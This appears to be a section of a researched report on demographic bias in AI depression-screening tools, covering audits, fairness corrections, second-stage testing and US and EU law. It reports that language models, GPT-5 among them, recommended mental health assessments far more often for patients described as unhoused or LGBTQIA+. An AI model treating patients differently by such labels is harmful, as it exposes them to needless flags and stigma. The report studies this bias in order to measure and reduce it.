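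Reports of the *Nature Medicine* study differ on what one widely repeated figure compares. Down To Earth's *Health AI tools suggest more tests to high-income individuals* reports that models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times more often than clinically indicated. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* gives the same figure but compares them with other groups of patients. If the first version is right, at most one in six of those recommendations was justified, whereas the second version doesn't establish how many were.

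A tool also gets information about real patients differently than it does in these cases. A medical record may state that someone is unhoused, but a voice recording usually does not, so these results apply best to tools that use records or referral notes.

### Children in social care

Changing what counts as a case can reverse which sex a tool flags. Crowley, Parkin and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care*, linked health, education and care records for 26,820 children aged 10 to 17 in Wales. They counted a child as having a mental health problem if a doctor had diagnosed one, or if the child had used or was on the waiting list for specialist mental health services. The label covered anxiety, eating disorders, self-harm and other problems as well as depression.

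Their best model had an AUC of 0.75. It caught a larger share of boys with problems than of girls with problems, and wrongly flagged a larger share of boys without them. Kintsugi Voice had the opposite pattern. One likely reason is that recorded problems were more common among boys in Wales (21.3%, against 18.4% of girls), whereas depression is more common in women. The Welsh label cannot show whether girls had fewer problems or services noticed fewer of theirs.

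The same model caught none of the Black children who had a recorded problem, so a service relying on it would have had no help finding them. This result could be chance, because the model had low sensitivity in every group and the test data included few Black children. A model that catches 20% of children with problems, for example, would miss all ten in a group of ten about 11% of the time. A simpler model, trained to give missed cases more weight, also did worse for Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity children, which is better evidence of a real difference.

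### What ten depressed participants can tell

The same difficulty affects most audits, because the smallest groups often contain only a handful of depressed people. If a tool catches 7 of the 10 depressed people in a group, its estimated sensitivity there is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 93%. The tool could be missing almost two-thirds of depressed people in that group, or only 7%. Catching 70 of 100 would narrow the interval to between 60% and 79%.

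Comparing two small groups is even harder. Suppose the tool catches 7 of 10 depressed people in one group and 2 of 10 in another. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time, even if the tool worked equally well in both groups.

A recent study of facial video shows how small these numbers get. *Context Matters* (Bilalpur, Hinduja and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to detect depression from faces. The older way feeds measurements of facial and head movements into a simple classifier, while the newer way uses features that a large neural network has learned from millions of face images. The study tested both on video of 148 mothers discussing a problem with their child, and on 135 clinical interviews with 50 patients in treatment for depression.

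Seven of the 50 patients were non-White, and they took part in 16 of the interviews. All 50 had depression at the start, so an interview counted as "not depressed" if the patient scored below 15 on a clinician's rating scale, as happened in 40% of all the interviews. If the share was the same among the 16, the false-positive rate for non-White patients is based on about six interviews, and a different result in one of them would change the rate by about 16 percentage points.

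Bilalpur and colleagues measure fairness with the equalized odds ratio. They divide the lower group sensitivity by the higher, do the same for false-positive rates, and keep the smaller result, so 1 means the groups have equal rates. Across racial groups in the patient interviews, the neural network scored 0.54 and a classifier based on facial muscle movements scored 0.87.

A ratio of 0.54 could mean that the tool caught 90% of depressed people in one group and 49% in the other, or that it wrongly flagged 10% of well people in one group and 5.4% in the other, which would be far less serious. The ratio also does not show which group did worse. A high ratio does not show that a tool is useful, because flagging people by coin toss would also give a ratio close to 1 in a large sample. The main versions of these tools had an average of sensitivity and specificity between 58% and 63%, not far above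 the 50% expected from a coin toss.

In the study's results, the older approach was fairer than the neural network in the patient interviews, and the two were about equally fair among the mothers. The conclusion swaps the two settings, so anyone quoting the study should use the results.

### Earlier audits

Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, carried out what they describe as the first study of how depression classifiers trained on social media perform in different demographic groups. They used two collections of Twitter users, half of whom had written that they had a diagnosis of depression. The team had no record of anyone's race, and used software to infer race and gender from the tweets, keeping only users for whom it was confident. They then trained simple word-based classifiers and measured F1, the score that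 combines precision and sensitivity:

| Group | Collection of 950 users | Collection of 2,800 users |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Women of colour | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| White men | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Men of colour | 0.76 | 0.45 |

Women of colour got by far the worst results in the smaller collection but the best in the larger one, where men of colour got the worst, even though the larger collection includes part of the smaller one. Aguirre and colleagues had to combine Asian, Black and Hispanic users into one group because there were so few of them. The training portion of the smaller collection had no Hispanic men.

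Unequal group sizes in the training data did not seem to fully explain the gaps, since the classifiers still made more errors for people of colour when trained on equal numbers of users from each group. In the smaller dataset, depressed users of colour did not use first-person pronouns more than the controls did, which fits the later Facebook results of Rai and colleagues.

Park, Arunachalam and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Mobile Phone–Based Mental Health Assessment Algorithms*, used call records and other phone data from 34 men and 21 women. They labeled participants by whether they scored above or below the middle of the group on a short questionnaire about general mental health. The best model correctly classified 87% of men and 71% of women, and its false-positive rates for the two groups differed by 33 percentage points.

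The 33-point gap in false positives is a gap in missed cases, because in this study a "positive" result means good mental health. A false positive is a person with poor mental health whom the model classed as well. The paper gives the size of the gap but not its direction. Women were probably missed more often, since the model was less accurate for them and the other error rate barely differed between the sexes. If about half of the women scored below the middle, their false positive rate was calculated from about ten people.

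In the third early audit, *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments*, Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues analysed the faces, voices, words and heart rates of 73 people in video interviews, 51 of whom had a clinical diagnosis of some mental health condition. F1 was higher for men than for women, for White than for Asian or Black participants, and for people aged 40 or over than for younger ones. Only 22 people had no condition, so the estimates of false alarms rested on about seven people on average in each of the three racial groups. The team excluded two Hispanic participants from the comparison by race and two non-binary participants from the comparison by gender because those groups were too small to analyse.

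All three studies nevertheless report very small margins of error or p-values below 0.001. These seem to come from running the analysis about 100 times on reshuffled or resampled versions of the same data and treating each run as a fresh observation. Repeating the analysis reduces the effect of chance in how the data were split, but not in which people joined the study. With more runs, the p-value would keep shrinking even if nobody new took part.

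### Which findings recur

The nine audits differ in almost every respect:

| Audit | Data | Label | Groups that fared worse | What it reports by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 555 interviews | Clinical interview | Women and non-White people | Accuracy |
| Omar and colleagues, nine models | 500 invented emergency cases | None | Unhoused, bisexual and transgender patients, flagged more | Rate of recommendations |
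| Omar and colleagues, GPT-5 | 500 invented emergency cases | None | Several LGBTQIA+ groups, always flagged | Rate of recommendations |
| *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* | Invented bowel cases | None | Unhoused, poorer and some transgender patients, flagged more | Odds ratios |
| Crowley and colleagues | Records of 26,820 children | Diagnosis or contact with services | Girls and Black children, missed more; boys, wrongly flagged more | Sensitivity and specificity |
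| Bilalpur and colleagues | Video of 148 mothers and 50 patients | Treatment history and PHQ-8, or clinician's rating | Not shown | Ratios |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Tweets | Self-reported diagnosis | Women of colour or men of colour | F1 and average gaps |
| Park and colleagues | Phone data from 55 people | General questionnaire | Women, probably missed more | Accuracy and gaps |
| Jiang and colleagues | 73 video interviews | Clinical diagnosis | Women, Asian and Black people, and younger adults | F1 and ratios |

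None of the depression audits in the table publishes a false-alarm rate for each group. Only Crowley and colleagues do, as specificity, and their model predicts any mental health problem in children. Aguirre and colleagues report an average gap between groups in "equal opportunity", but they describe it as a gap in false-positive rates, and the term normally refers to sensitivity.

The best-supported pattern is that language models recommend mental health assessments more often for patients described as unhoused or transgender. The effects were large and appeared in two sets of invented cases and in several models. Because the cases were otherwise identical, other differences between patients cannot explain the pattern. Nobody has yet shown how often it happens with real patients.

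Tools also tend to perform worse for women on overall measures, as in the studies by Zhu, Park, Jiang and their colleagues, but the tools make different kinds of errors. LLaMA 3 raised too many false alarms about women, while Park's phone model probably missed more cases among them. A clinic told only that a tool was "less accurate for women" would not know whether to raise or lower the threshold.

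Results by race are the least settled. Four audits found worse performance for at least some people of colour, which is more agreement than I would expect from chance. But each relied on small or merged groups, and the worst-served group differed between two collections of tweets from the same research team. Adler and colleagues' phone study suggests that income and employment matter too, but of these audits, only those that used invented patients examined either.

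None of these audits covers the leading models of late 2026. The newest full-size model among them is GPT-5, and the newest model tested against real diagnoses is GPT-5 Mini. Results for one model are a poor guide to the next. According to *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, earlier research found that accuracy at identifying major depression in written cases ranged from near chance to near perfect across ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

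Running a newer model on Zhu and colleagues' 555 transcripts would probably cost little. If the testers published each group's true and false positives and negatives, anyone could calculate both error rates. With perhaps 50 depressed women and 30 depressed men, the test could detect only large differences between the sexes in missed cases. It would measure false alarms much more precisely, because well over 200 participants of each sex were not depressed.

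## What corrections do to the number of false alarms

When an audit finds that a tool misses more depressed people in one group than in another, its developers can change the training data, the training objective, the cut-offs or, with a language model, the prompt. Most of these corrections flag more people in the group with more missed cases, fewer people in the other group, or both. They seldom make the tool much better at telling depressed people from well ones, so making errors more equal usually moves false alarms from one group to another or increases them overall.

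### Reweighting and separate thresholds

Reweighting gives each person in the training data a weight so that depression looks equally common in every group. The weight is the share of all participants with that person's label, divided by the share of the person's own group with that label. In the interviews that Hu and colleagues used for training, 30% of all speakers were depressed, including 38% of the women and 24% of the men, so a depressed woman would get a weight of about 0.8 and a depressed man about 1.26. With these weights, sex alone no longer predicts depression in the training data, so training does not reward scoring a voice higher just because it sounds female.

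Dang and colleagues tested reweighting and four other methods on their four datasets, which range from 911 to 461,033 people. The models predicted depression mostly from circumstances such as income, illness and lifestyle, and were only moderately accurate, with the average of sensitivity and specificity between 62% and 73%.

Before any correction, the models caught a larger share of depressed women than of depressed men in three of the datasets, by 11 to 41 percentage points. In the US survey they also caught a larger share of depressed people on low incomes than on high incomes, and reweighting cut that gap from 25 points to 9. Dang and colleagues give each group's false-positive rates in a supplement and report that they were consistent with the gaps in sensitivity, their main measure.

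Reweighting reportedly raises sensitivity in the disfavoured group and lowers the false-positive rate in the favoured group. In the income example, the "favoured" people are the poor, whose low incomes had raised their scores. Fewer false alarms are good for poor people who are not depressed, but a model that flags fewer poor people will normally also detect fewer of those who are.

The clinic with two groups of 2,000 people, 15% of them depressed in group A and 5% in group B, makes the exchange easier to see. Suppose it starts with a calibrated score and flags everyone with a risk of 10% or more. Reweighting makes depression look 10% common in both groups. A score of 10% then stands for a real risk of 15% in A and 5% in B, the two cut-offs that equalize the error rates. The last row of the table shows a different correction, which lowers the cut-off in B alone:

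| | False alarms in A | False alarms in B | Depressed people found in A | Depressed people found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated score, no correction | 354 | 154 | 269 | 75 |
| Reweighted training data | 255 | 285 | 255 | 85 |
| Lower cut-off for B only | 354 | 304 | 269 | 86 |

Reweighting causes 99 fewer false alarms in group A and 131 more in group B. It finds 10 more depressed people in B and 14 fewer in A. Lowering the cut-off only in B finds 11 more depressed people there and leaves A's results unchanged, but it adds about 150 false alarms, or nearly 14 for each extra case found. These figures are for a model that can infer each person's group and makes full use of it, so the changes would probably be smaller with a real model.

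The second correction resembles a method that Dang and colleagues designed. For each group with low sensitivity, their program tries every cut-off between 0 and 1 and keeps the one that brings the group's sensitivity closest to that of the whole training population. Everyone else keeps the standard cut-off of 0.5. Dang and colleagues accept that this produces more false alarms in the disadvantaged group. They suggest it for primary care, where the aim is to send more people for evaluation and they consider a missed case the worse error. For specialist clinics that have to ration their resources, they prefer reweighting.

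Dang and colleagues compared all five methods across 32 combinations of model, dataset and patient characteristic. Their own method ranked first in 18 and reweighting in 12. The ranking used a score that combined average accuracy with the gap in sensitivity, so extra false alarms counted only through their effect on accuracy. They also found that correcting for one characteristic often made the model less fair on another. In the smallest dataset, every method for equalizing sensitivity between the sexes made the model noticeably less accurate.

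*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* reports more about false alarms, though it concerns opioid addiction, not depression. It tested corrections on four kinds of model that predict who will leave treatment early. Separate thresholds narrowed the gap in false-positive rates between Black and White patients, partly by raising the rate for White patients. In some cases the rate rose for both groups while the gap shrank, so a developer who reported only the gap would present a worse result for everyone as an improvement. Reweighting cut the gap between younger and older patients from 10.8 points to 2.6 in one model, but widened it from 4.4 to 7.4 in another.

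Nevertheless, a clinic that insists on equal error rates will probably end up with separate cut-offs. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites a proof that the best rule with equal sensitivity, or with equal false-positive rates, always uses a separate cut-off for each group. If the rule must instead satisfy predictive parity, the best one sometimes flags people below a cut-off in one group, which in screening would mean offering assessments to the members of that group least likely to be depressed.

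*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of software that identifies struggling students, adapted a method that forces every group towards the same flag rate, however common the problem is in each group. This necessarily lowers sensitivity in the groups whose own rates are furthest from the target. The study treats all such corrections as ways to reallocate a limited amount of help, which also describes the two-group clinic well.

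### Removing clues to group membership

The simplest correction is to delete the group variable before training, but it never ranked first in Dang and colleagues' 32 comparisons. They conclude that the bias must also lie in the other variables, as one would expect when income, illness and lifestyle all carry information about which group a person belongs to.

A stronger method, the disparate impact remover, rewrites those other variables too. It uses each person's rank within their own group to adjust the values so that every group has the same distribution. A man whose pitch is higher than 70% of men's would get the same value as a woman whose pitch is higher than 70% of women's. This corrects for a cue whose usual level differs between groups. It can't help when a cue has no link to depression in one group, as with the word "I" among Black Facebook users, because a person's rank on that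 cue gives no information about depression. If one group really is more often depressed, the adjustment also removes that difference from the variables.

Hu and colleagues correct the score rather than the recordings. They train one small network that takes only the speaker's gender and another that takes both gender and voice, and combine the two. When the model is used, they subtract what it would have predicted from gender alone. One of their two voice models flagged women 2.6 times as often as men before this correction and 0.72 times as often afterwards, while its overall accuracy rose from 68% to 70%.

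They tested on only 47 people, few enough to work out the individual counts from the published scores. The table gives them for that model, along with two older corrections. One of these trains on 19 speakers from each combination of sex and diagnosis, and the other creates artificial speakers by blending the features of real ones:

| Correction | Depressed women caught (of 7) | Depressed men caught (of 7) | Well women flagged (of 17) | Well men flagged (of 16) |
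|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Equal numbers in training | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Artificial speakers | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Subtracting the effect of gender | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Subtracting the effect of gender left the number of detected cases at seven and reduced false alarms from eight to seven. The model caught two more depressed men but two fewer depressed women, and it raised three fewer false alarms among women but two more among men. Training on equal numbers of men and women instead left false alarms at eight. That model detected one case fewer, probably because it had less data to learn from.

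The second model's results were a little better. It caught 11 of the 14 depressed people after the correction and 10 before, with five false alarms both times. A difference of one person could easily be due to chance, so the method probably redistributes errors with little or no loss of accuracy. That is worthwhile for men with undetected depression. For women, it means fewer false alarms but more missed cases, and nobody asked them which error they would prefer.

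Corrections to speech models can also have very little effect on false alarms. *The Voice of Equity* (2026) tested several on two models that detect cognitive impairment from speech. Converting voices, reweighting and adjusting the outputs each changed the false-positive rates of men and women by about three percentage points or less. The effects on false alarms and sensitivity often differed, so one can't be inferred from the other.

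### Penalties on the worst-served group

Developers can also build fairness into training. Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, tested this on transcripts from the DAIC-WOZ interviews, with PHQ-8 scores as labels. They used 184 participants to compare ethnic groups and 186 to compare men and women. Their main model was Mental-RoBERTa, a small language model trained on mental health text, which they trained further to recognise depression in the transcripts.

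Training normally tries to reduce the average error over everyone. Junias and colleagues tried two alternatives:

- The worst-group penalty looks only at the group with the largest error at that moment, so training keeps working on whichever group the model serves worst.
- The gap penalty keeps the average error but adds a charge proportional to the largest difference in error between any two groups.

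Junias and colleagues do not publish false-positive rates, but a reader can recover them. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so specificity is twice the balanced accuracy minus sensitivity, and the false-positive rate is 1 minus that. Each cell in the table gives the share of depressed people flagged, then the share of well people flagged:

| Group | No correction | Worst-group penalty | Gap penalty |
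|---|---|---|---|
| White | 71%, 20% | 63%, 33% | 98%, 84% |
| African American | 46%, 4% | 74%, 29% | 98%, 85% |
| Hispanic | 0%, 0% | 88%, 31% | 100%, 84% |

Without a correction, the model flagged no Hispanic participants. With the worst-group penalty, it flagged 88% of those who were depressed, but also wrongly flagged nearly a third of those who were not. The increase from 0% to 88% is based on only three depressed Hispanic participants, the same three in repeated runs.

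The model missed more of the White participants who were depressed and flagged more of those who were well. A shift in the cut-off can't explain both changes, so the model had become worse at telling depressed White speakers from well ones, perhaps because the penalty directed training elsewhere.

The group sizes in the paper do not add up to 184, so the totals here are approximate. The reading that best fits the published precision puts 33 depressed and 124 well people in the three groups. On that reading, the worst-group penalty raised the number of detected cases from about 19 to between 22 and 23 and the number of false alarms from about 13 to 39, or roughly seven extra false alarms per extra case. A clinic would accept this exchange only if it considered a missed case worse than about seven false alarms.

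The gap penalty produced the most equal results, but the tool was useless because it flagged about 84% of well people in every group. Equally bad results for every group satisfy a penalty on differences, and training seems to have led to that solution.

The fairness score did not reflect this. Junias and colleagues call it equalized odds, but they calculate it as 1 minus the difference in sensitivity between two groups, which is equal opportunity. Because the score depends only on sensitivity, a tool that flagged everyone would score 1. The gap penalty scored 0.98 for Hispanic and White participants and almost 1 for African American and White participants.

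Precision could also mislead readers. In the comparison by sex, the worst-group penalty raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 32% among men and from 8% to 35% among women, yet the reported precision for men rose from 0.61 to 0.69. The team had cut every combination of sex and diagnosis to 19 people, so half of the men in the reduced sample were depressed, and the figures are consistent with the corrected model having been tested on that sample. In the full collection, 19 of 101 men were depressed, and only about a third of the men flagged there would have been depressed.

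### Fairness instructions in a prompt

Junias and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from 2024, which needs no training on the interviews. They showed it one, three or five labeled interviews and asked it to classify another. The plain prompt asked only for a label. A second prompt also listed signs to look for, such as frequent use of "I" and negative words. A third kept the list and told the model to treat people equally regardless of gender, race and other characteristics, and to avoid stereotypes.

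The false-positive rates below are again calculated from sensitivity and balanced accuracy, and rounding in the published figures could shift them by a point or two:

| Prompt | Depressed men flagged | Depressed women flagged | Well men flagged | Well women flagged | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example, plain | 74% | 81% | 36% | 23% | 0.93 |
| One example, list of signs | 80% | 85% | 40% | 29% | 0.95 |
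| One example, list and fairness instruction | 78% | 81% | 38% | 27% | 0.97 |
| Five examples, plain | 77% | 79% | 39% | 25% | 0.98 |
| Five examples, list of signs | 87% | 92% | 61% | 54% | 0.95 |
| Five examples, list and fairness instruction | 88% | 87% | 58% | 49% | 0.99 |

Junias and colleagues conclude that the fairness instruction reduced gender bias when the prompt included one example. Compared with a prompt that had the same list of signs but no fairness instruction, it narrowed the gender gap mainly because the model identified fewer depressed women. These changes are only a few points, and results varied by about ten points across the 20 trials, so the changes may be due to chance.

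The list of signs had a much larger effect. With five examples, it raised the false-positive rate among men from 39% to 61%. Adding the fairness instruction lowered the rate only to 58%, with a fairness score of 0.99. A developer who chose the prompt by that score would pick one that wrongly flags 58% of men without depression over one that wrongly flags 39%.

GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged more men than women under every prompt, whereas Kintsugi Voice flagged well women more often than well men. With the plain prompt and one example, GPT-4o-mini also caught fewer of the depressed men, so only 38% of the men it flagged were depressed, against 67% of the women. Neither the prompt's wording nor the number of examples consistently reduced the differences between ethnic groups. Newer models may respond differently to such instructions, and the same test would show this if it counted the well people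 who are flagged.

### A second test before anyone acts

These corrections all change the tool. A clinic can also change what follows a flag, for example by giving flagged people a second test before a clinician sees them. Among the 100 adults, a first test as accurate as the PHQ-9 flags 9 depressed people and 13 well ones. If the second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, it flags 15% of the 13 well people, or about 2, and 85% of the 9 depressed people, or about 8. The share of flags that are right rises from 41% to 80%, and clinicians assess 10 people instead of 22.

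Adding a second test leads to about 11 fewer false alarms and about 1.4 more missed cases per 100 people screened. It is therefore worthwhile if a missed case is less than eight times as bad as a false alarm, which is more likely in a clinic with a long waiting list than in one that can assess all 22 people quickly.

Questionnaire studies have found a similar effect. *Accuracy of the PHQ-2 Alone and in Combination With the PHQ-9* (2020) pooled studies of a two-step procedure. Patients first answer the PHQ-2, the PHQ-9's opening questions on low mood and loss of interest, and only those scoring 2 or more continue to the full questionnaire. Compared with the PHQ-9 alone, the two steps had higher specificity and similar sensitivity, because a short first step with a low cut-off misses few people whom the full questionnaire would have flagged. The steps share two questions, though, so their errors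 are far from independent and the reduction in false alarms must be smaller than in the example.

The first step matters most, because nobody re-examines the people it clears. An international consortium recommended a similar sequence for pregnant women and new mothers, starting with the PHQ-2 and then using the Edinburgh scale, a questionnaire designed for that period. The PHQ-2's accuracy in that setting had hardly been studied. In *The limited screening accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-2 in detecting depression*, Gigantesco, Palumbo and colleagues (2021) compared the two questionnaires in 1,155 Italian women and found that the PHQ-2 had limited accuracy.

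A second test removes a smaller share of false alarms among people whose way of speaking leads both tests to flag them wrongly. Suppose the first test wrongly flags 27 of the 89 well people in a group (30%) because they often say "I" or talk about tiredness. If the second test relies on similar cues, it may wrongly flag about half of them again, leaving 13 false alarms. In a group for which both tests work well, false alarms would fall from 13 to 2. The first group had twice as many false alarms as the other group after one test, and has more than six times as many after two, even though its own number has halved.

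Missed cases can also become more unequal between groups. If each test detects 85% of depressed people in one group and 60% in another, and the errors are independent, requiring a positive result on both tests lowers detection to 72% and 36%. The gap grows from 25 to 36 percentage points.

The remedy is a second test that can go wrong in different ways from the first. Following a voice model with a language model that reads a transcript of the same recording works poorly, because both depend on what the person happened to say and how they said it. A conversation with someone who speaks the patient's language and can ask whether tiredness comes from night shifts or low mood is a much better check. Because it is also the most expensive option, a clinic could reserve it for the groups with many false alarms in its audits.

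### Consent, records and monitoring

Three further measures limit the harm of false alarms without changing the number of flags. They rest on argument more than on trials.

Patients should know about the screening and be able to refuse it. A questionnaire's purpose is fairly obvious, but a voice tool can score a recording made for another reason, such as a telehealth visit. People worried about a visa, a custody case or a pilot's licence have good reason to want a choice. But those who refuse never get a score, and if they come mostly from one group, that group's depressed members will go undetected more often. A clinic should therefore also count refusals by group.

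A clinic can also keep an automated flag out of the permanent medical record until a clinician has confirmed it. The flag could sit in a work list that staff clear after the assessment. This protects a wrongly flagged person from later readers who would mistake the flag for a finding. However, a doctor in another department won't see a flag that nobody has followed up, and that patient may be depressed. A deadline for staff to assess the person or record that they tried would help.

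Finally, the clinic has to count false alarms in each group after launch. Clinicians assess only flagged people, so they learn how many flags were wrong but not how many people without depression the tool did not flag. The simplest workable figure is the number of false alarms per 100 people screened in each group, which comes close to the false-positive rate when most people screened do not have depression. The clinic can find missed cases only by interviewing people the tool did not flag.

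Clinics collect data on small groups slowly. After a clinic has screened 100 people from a group, 89 of them well, an observed false-positive rate of 15% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. After 1,000 people, the margin is a little over two points. Flagged people who never attend an assessment also complicate the count. If uninsured patients skip assessments more often, more of their false alarms remain unconfirmed, and the tool looks more accurate for them than it is.

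### What US and EU law says about these corrections

In the United States the main rule is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination on the basis of race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), that includes any provider that takes Medicare payments. The section of the implementing regulation on software, *45 C.F.R. § 92.210*, bans providers from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". Providers also have an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs measuring race, sex or the other protected characteristics. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. A letter from the civil rights office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defines decision support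 tools as any automated or non-automated method that supports clinical decisions, which is broad enough to include a PHQ-9 form.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation, but the section on decision support tools was not among them. According to the department's notice in the Federal Register (2026), the ruling removed only the provisions that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, and everything else remains in force. The online code of regulations, the eCFR, still lists gender identity next to sexual orientation among the protected grounds, but the department can no longer enforce that item. A transgender patient whom a language model flags because of a label in the record has therefore lost one route of complaint that a gay patient in the same position still has.

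The regulation does not mention thresholds, but a cut-off that depends on a patient's race or sex makes that characteristic an input, so it falls under the duty to identify and reduce risk. The National Law Review reports the civil rights office's view that tools which adjust their output for a patient's race may create or contribute to discrimination. The office was worried about adjustments that could worsen patients' care, whereas a lower cut-off would be meant to find missed cases. A provider could make that argument, but would have to defend the practice. A cut-off set by sex might be easier to defend if validation studies show that the usual one under-diagnoses men.

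A tool that uses race or sex to correct a bias can attract more legal scrutiny than a biased tool that never receives either as an input, such as one that infers sex from pitch. The general ban on discrimination still applies to the biased tool, but the duty to look for risk focuses on tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic. DLA Piper notes that the rule does not directly address implicit bias, which the firm considers the source of much of the bias in health-care AI.

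Federal policy has also turned against discrimination claims based on unequal results alone. An executive order of April 2025 set out to eliminate "disparate-impact liability", which applies to practices that disadvantage a group without intending to. The Justice Department then removed such provisions from its civil rights regulations, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2025), and the U.S. Department of Transportation has done the same. Neither rule changes the health department's regulations, but the trend makes it harder to challenge a screening tool for raising more false alarms in one ethnic group. The ban on deliberately treating people differently by race remains in place, and a race-specific threshold could be challenged under it.

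The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, which applies to health care, bans neutral-looking practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless they serve a legitimate aim and are appropriate and necessary. A tool that wrongly flagged far more people from one ethnic group could be challenged even if its developers never intended the disparity. The directive also bans less favourable treatment because of race, but it lets member states keep or adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to race. A court would have to decide whether a lower screening cut-off counts as such a measure.

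European clinics may also lack the data to set group thresholds, or even to check whether they are needed. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of data on health and on racial or ethnic origin, but not on sex. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. They may process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under safeguards that include deleting the data afterwards. This helps a developer who wants to reweight a training set, but it does not allow a clinic to ask for a patient's ethnicity in order to choose a cut-off. In Europe, a threshold set by sex is therefore much more practical than one set by race.
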